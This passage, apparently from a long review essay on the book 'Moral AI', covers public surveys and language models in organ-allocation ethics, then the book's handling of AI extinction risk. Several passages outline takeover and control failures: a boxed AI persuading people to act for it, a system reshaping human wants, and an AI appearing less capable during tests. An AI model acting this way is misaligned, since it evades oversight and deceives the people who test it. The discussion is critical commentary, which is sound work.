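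This reply helps the authors against Szczęch but creates a difficulty for their surveys, because people who see one pair of patients at a time cannot say what they want from the rule as a whole. Flanigan and Si prove that some concerns, such as avoiding disproportionate harm to a protected group, can be undetectable in pairwise comparisons. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) by asking about results for the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant. Their participants answered about 40 questions each. A policy designed around the answers achieved 95 per cent of the best score possible with hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for the current American policy. The comparison favours the new policy because the team built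 it to maximise that score. Still, the study shows that researchers can ask the public what an allocation system should achieve and have a computer work out how to achieve it. No method based on a language model predicted the participants' answers more accurately than simple weights did.

### Why the public's judgment should count

Szczęch also thinks the book doesn't sufficiently explain the "democratic" basis of the proposal. The 2021 paper gives several reasons for consulting the public. Hospital ethics committees are short of time and prone to groupthink, and their members often have different values from the local community. The public's concerns may be valid even where experts don't share them. The public also pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented, and people who feel ignored may stop supporting the hospital.

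These are good reasons to ask people, but they do not show that a statistical summary of the answers has democratic authority. Unlike voters, survey respondents cannot argue with each other before a decision or remove the people who made it. Correcting the answers for error adds another problem, because the system may then recommend something that few respondents said. The system's defenders would have to persuade respondents that the recommendation reflects what they really think.

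One alternative to surveying people is to ask a language model. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared nine models' choices of kidney recipient with existing data from three groups of 289, 150 and 132 people. The models usually agreed with the majority in easy cases but often disagreed with it in controversial ones. Some preferred the patient with fewer dependants, and several gave drinking habits more weight than age, which people did not. In one set of 14 cases, 17 per cent of the human answers went against the majority, while no model went against its own usual choice more than about 6 per cent of the time. When a coin flip was an option, people chose it far more often than the models did.

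Training on human choices helped. The best of four smaller models went from predicting 58 per cent of people's decisions to 77 per cent, about as good as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. But the trained models missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had been undecided. The nine models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are several generations old, so newer ones may do better. The result gives Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer part of an answer to Szczęch, because at least those models could not replace asking people what they think about kidney allocation. It does not show whether the public's view should decide the matter, or whether correcting that view improves it.

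Thirteen of the 20 people in the interview study thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining such interviews with citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss a policy until they reach agreement. An assembly would let participants argue for their views, which a survey does not, and would make the proposal more democratic than the book's version.

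## How the book treats catastrophic risk, and how that was received

Chapter 2 of *Moral AI*, "Can AI be safe?", covers catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take control away from people. But according to both Ethics Unwrapped and Szczęch, most of the chapter is about lesser harms, many of which AI already causes.

### Extinction and present harms in Chapter 2

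According to Szczęch, the authors begin by observing that AI, like other technologies, carries risks, and that the greatest fear is the theoretical possibility of human extinction. They then show that well-informed people disagree about this possibility. Ethics Unwrapped picks out two quotations on page 45. In one, the physicist Stephen Hawking warns that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race". In the other, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compares worrying about "evil" AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

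This pair of opinions is a little unfair to the worried side because it sets a physicist against someone who builds AI. By the time the book came out, some of the most eminent AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had publicly called extinction a serious risk.

The chapter probably contains more on loss of control than either review suggests. In his slides on the book, Conitzer gives a page under Chapter 2 to superintelligence, meaning systems that can outthink people in every area. He mentions two standard illustrations: a factory AI that pursues its goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else, and King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food. In both cases, a literal instruction carried out with great power causes harm without any malice.

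Conitzer then lists three proposed fixes that he thinks "seem problematic". He doesn't give his reasons on the slide, but the usual objections are easy to state:

- Give the system no physical means of acting. It could still persuade people to act for it.
- Tell it to minimise human suffering. Killing everyone would achieve that, as Sinnott-Armstrong pointed out to Sergay about a similar instruction.
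- Tell it to learn what humans really want. People want incompatible things, and a powerful system might find it easier to change their wants than to satisfy them.

Conitzer adds that even if somebody found a solution, other developers might not follow it. He also says the discussion has to stay mostly abstract because nobody has a superintelligence to test.

The list of present harms is longer. Besides the scams, deepfakes and misplaced trust that Ethics Unwrapped describes, Conitzer includes the exhaustion of people who have to monitor an AI, the loss of skills they no longer practise, and the psychological distance that AI can put between people and what they do. Szczęch reports that the authors think military AI can make attacks more effective and reduce accidental casualties, but might also help terrorists. The authors also discuss how social media companies use AI to hold people's attention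 and show them advertisements.

The introduction has a similar emphasis. *Moral AI* opens with the cry that the robots are coming, and attributes the spread of this alarm partly to films such as *The Matrix*. It then gives one piece of good news and one piece of bad news for each of eleven fields, from transport to the environment. The deadliest item is an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa that went out of control and killed nine people. Loss of human control over the world does appear in the book's list of values, as the last example under safety, after robot surgeons.

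This emphasis may come partly from the book's broad definition of AI. The authors chose it because many of the ethical issues they discuss arise whether a system is mundane or as capable as a human, and they say that most of their proposals don't depend on how intelligent the system is. This approach is reasonable for privacy or bias, since a simple program can leak medical records as easily as an advanced one. But it works badly for catastrophic risk, which depends almost entirely on how capable the system is.

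### What the authors have said elsewhere

Conitzer had publicly taken a side in the disagreement that page 45 presents before the book came out. He signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center published it on 30 May 2023, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), about eight months before the book's publication. Ng answered the following week in an open letter, *Existential Risk?*, in which he expressed respect for some of the signatories and asked for a conversation about "realistic risks".

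His signature doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is, because the statement gives no probability and a person can sign it while believing, as the book's authors do, that careful people can make AI safe.

Conitzer's worry also differs from the paperclip story. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, he explains that AI systems will increasingly deal with each other directly, with little chance for people to step in. If each system pursues only its own objective, all of them may end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse than if they had cooperated. Conitzer thinks designers can avoid some of these traps because AI agents need not resemble human players. For example,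 two programs that can read each other's code could each commit to cooperate only if the other will. The book's material reflects some of this concern, since his slide of present-day safety concerns includes "AI-AI interactions".

Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong do not seem to have said publicly how seriously they take extinction. In her slides, Schaich Borg offers a "hopeful vision" in which human and artificial morality improve together, and warns that technical tools alone will not ensure that people use AI ethically. Sinnott-Armstrong discussed the book in a short video in May 2024, and the summary in Practical Ethics' *Moral AI And How We Get There with Prof Walter Sinnott-Armstrong* (2024) is about whether people can build and use AI ethically. Neither the slides nor the summary mentions extinction, but that does not show whether the two agree with Conitzer.

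Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer do share the cautious optimism of the preface. In it, they also thank the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and others for funding their research, and say that no funder is responsible for what they wrote.

### "Slightly more sanguine"

The most direct comment on this part of the book is a mild one from Ethics Unwrapped. Its reviewers write that the authors "seem slightly more sanguine regarding the apocalyptic dangers of AI than we are", and credit them with taking the lesser perils seriously. The reviewers also agree with the book that AI development will probably race ahead whether or not it threatens humanity's survival, because scientists enjoy discovery, companies want profits, and the United States and China each fear losing.

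A few months later, Ethics Unwrapped also reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The reviewers decline to endorse that conclusion. They say they are not experts, note that the experts disagree, and find the book's parables and science fiction plausible on the surface but hard to assess.

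The reviewers do feel qualified to judge the psychology, and they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about it. Researchers and investors have strong incentives to play down the risk of disaster. People tend to expect good outcomes, and they respond more to a rival's product launch than to a danger they can hardly picture. The reviewers add that the billions already spent make it harder to stop. They are less hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone can delay superintelligence until it is safe.

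The reviewers can agree with *Moral AI* that AI can be safe if people are thoughtful about it, but they doubt that people under so much pressure will be. This doubt is serious because the book's remedies depend on developers, companies and governments choosing to act well. Chapter 7 is partly about the same pressure, though, so "slightly" is a fair word for how much the reviewers and the book differ.

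Other readers, including Joseph Fins in his endorsement and the Swedish reader on Goodreads, see the book's lack of hyperbole as a strength. Peter Railton signed the extinction statement and also calls the book "judicious" in an endorsement reprinted by Independent Publishers Group. Endorsements are usually generous, but his example shows that someone can take the risk seriously and still approve of the book.

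Penguin describes the book's tone differently on its audiobook and print pages. On the audiobook page, Penguin calls it "a reassuring and thought-provoking guide" whose authors peel away "the exaggeration and alarm". On the print page, Penguin uses "balanced" instead of "reassuring" and "misleading arguments" instead of "alarm". "Balanced" is closer to the authors' own description, since they use the word in the preface to describe their aim.

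No AI safety researcher seems to have published a criticism of the book, so arguments against its priorities have to come from the wider debate about AI risk.

### Whether a small chance of extinction should come first

The case for concentrating on present harms is that they are certain and people know how to reduce them. A regulator can count deaths in self-driving cars before and after a new rule, but nobody can check whether a year of research made extinction less likely. Ng's comparison with overcrowding on Mars also implies that people can wait, because an uninhabited planet will not become overcrowded without warning.

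Those who put extinction first reply that the stakes can make up for a low probability. The simplest version of their argument is

expected lives saved = reduction in the chance of extinction × number of people alive

With eight billion people alive, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 lives. By this measure, it does more good than a road safety rule that is certain to save 1,000. The project would do as much good as the rule if it cut the chance by only one in eight million. If future generations that extinction would prevent are also counted, a much smaller cut would be enough.

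The weak point is the first number, which has to measure how much a project changes the chance of extinction. If nobody knows how to reduce a risk, that number is zero, however large the risk is. It could even be negative, if safety research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Some people also distrust any calculation in which a guess about an unlikely disaster outweighs a guaranteed benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that objection because they don't think the chance of extinction is small.

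They also answer Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars. A Martian population would grow visibly, but they argue that an AI might have an incentive to appear less capable than it is during tests, and that nobody knows when it would be too late to act. If they are right, it would be unwise to wait for clear evidence before acting.

*Moral AI* describes the present harms of AI, reports that experts disagree about extinction and, if Conitzer's slides are a guide, explains why controlling a superintelligence would be difficult. It appears not to weigh a small chance of extinction against present harms, since neither the reviews nor the slides contain any attempt to do so. This is a real omission in a book on ethics, because how to compare an unlikely catastrophe with a certain smaller harm is a moral question. A philosopher could have explained it to beginners in a page or two without taking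 a side.

The authors could reply that the two concerns don't have to compete, because better training for developers and stronger public policy might reduce both kinds of harm. But the concerns do conflict over one policy mentioned in the introduction. The authors write that pessimists want to stop AI or at least slow it down, while optimists oppose any attempt to do so. They answer that AI deserves both pessimism and optimism. That is sensible about AI's many uses, but it doesn't tell a reader whether to support a pause.

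Their proposal in Chapter 6 does not fill the gap either. Szczęch reports that they want to build human morality into AI partly to make its actions safer. *Safe AI and moral AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats safety and morality as separate properties. An AI that occasionally causes mild inconvenience can still count as safe, while one with more than a trivial chance of causing extinction is unsafe by anyone's standard. A kidney model that sometimes favours the wrong patient is useful because a surgeon can overrule it, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a system nobody could overrule. Conitzer seems to accept something like this, since he lists learning what humans want among the doubtful fixes for superintelligence.

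### How the list of AI's limits has aged

Chapter 1's list of AI's weaknesses (pages 18 to 33) is one reason the book might reassure readers about catastrophic risk. The two most relevant weaknesses are that AI could usually handle only one kind of task and that it could not make plans with many steps. A system with those limits would have great difficulty taking control of anything.

The authors did not present the list as permanent. They wrote that some systems were "at least getting close" to general AI, though a chatbot still could not drive a car. Conitzer titled his slide on the subject "Weaknesses of (today's?) AI" and added that it was getting harder to know what AI can't do.

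Both limits have since weakened a great deal. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, too late for Szczęch or Ethics Unwrapped to take into account. Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of professionals on most projects, and freelance work done on a computer is little guide to acting in the physical world, another weakness on the list. But an agent that does about two projects in five at least as well as a professional can plan and can do more than one kind of task.

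That removes one reason for thinking the question can wait, though it does not make extinction likely, since a capable system might still do what people want. Another item on the list, the difficulty of interpreting what an AI does, also becomes more serious. In a system that can do only one thing, this is mainly a problem for the people it treats unfairly, such as the defendants in Chapter 4, but in a system that can carry out long plans, it also makes a dangerous plan harder to notice in time to stop it.
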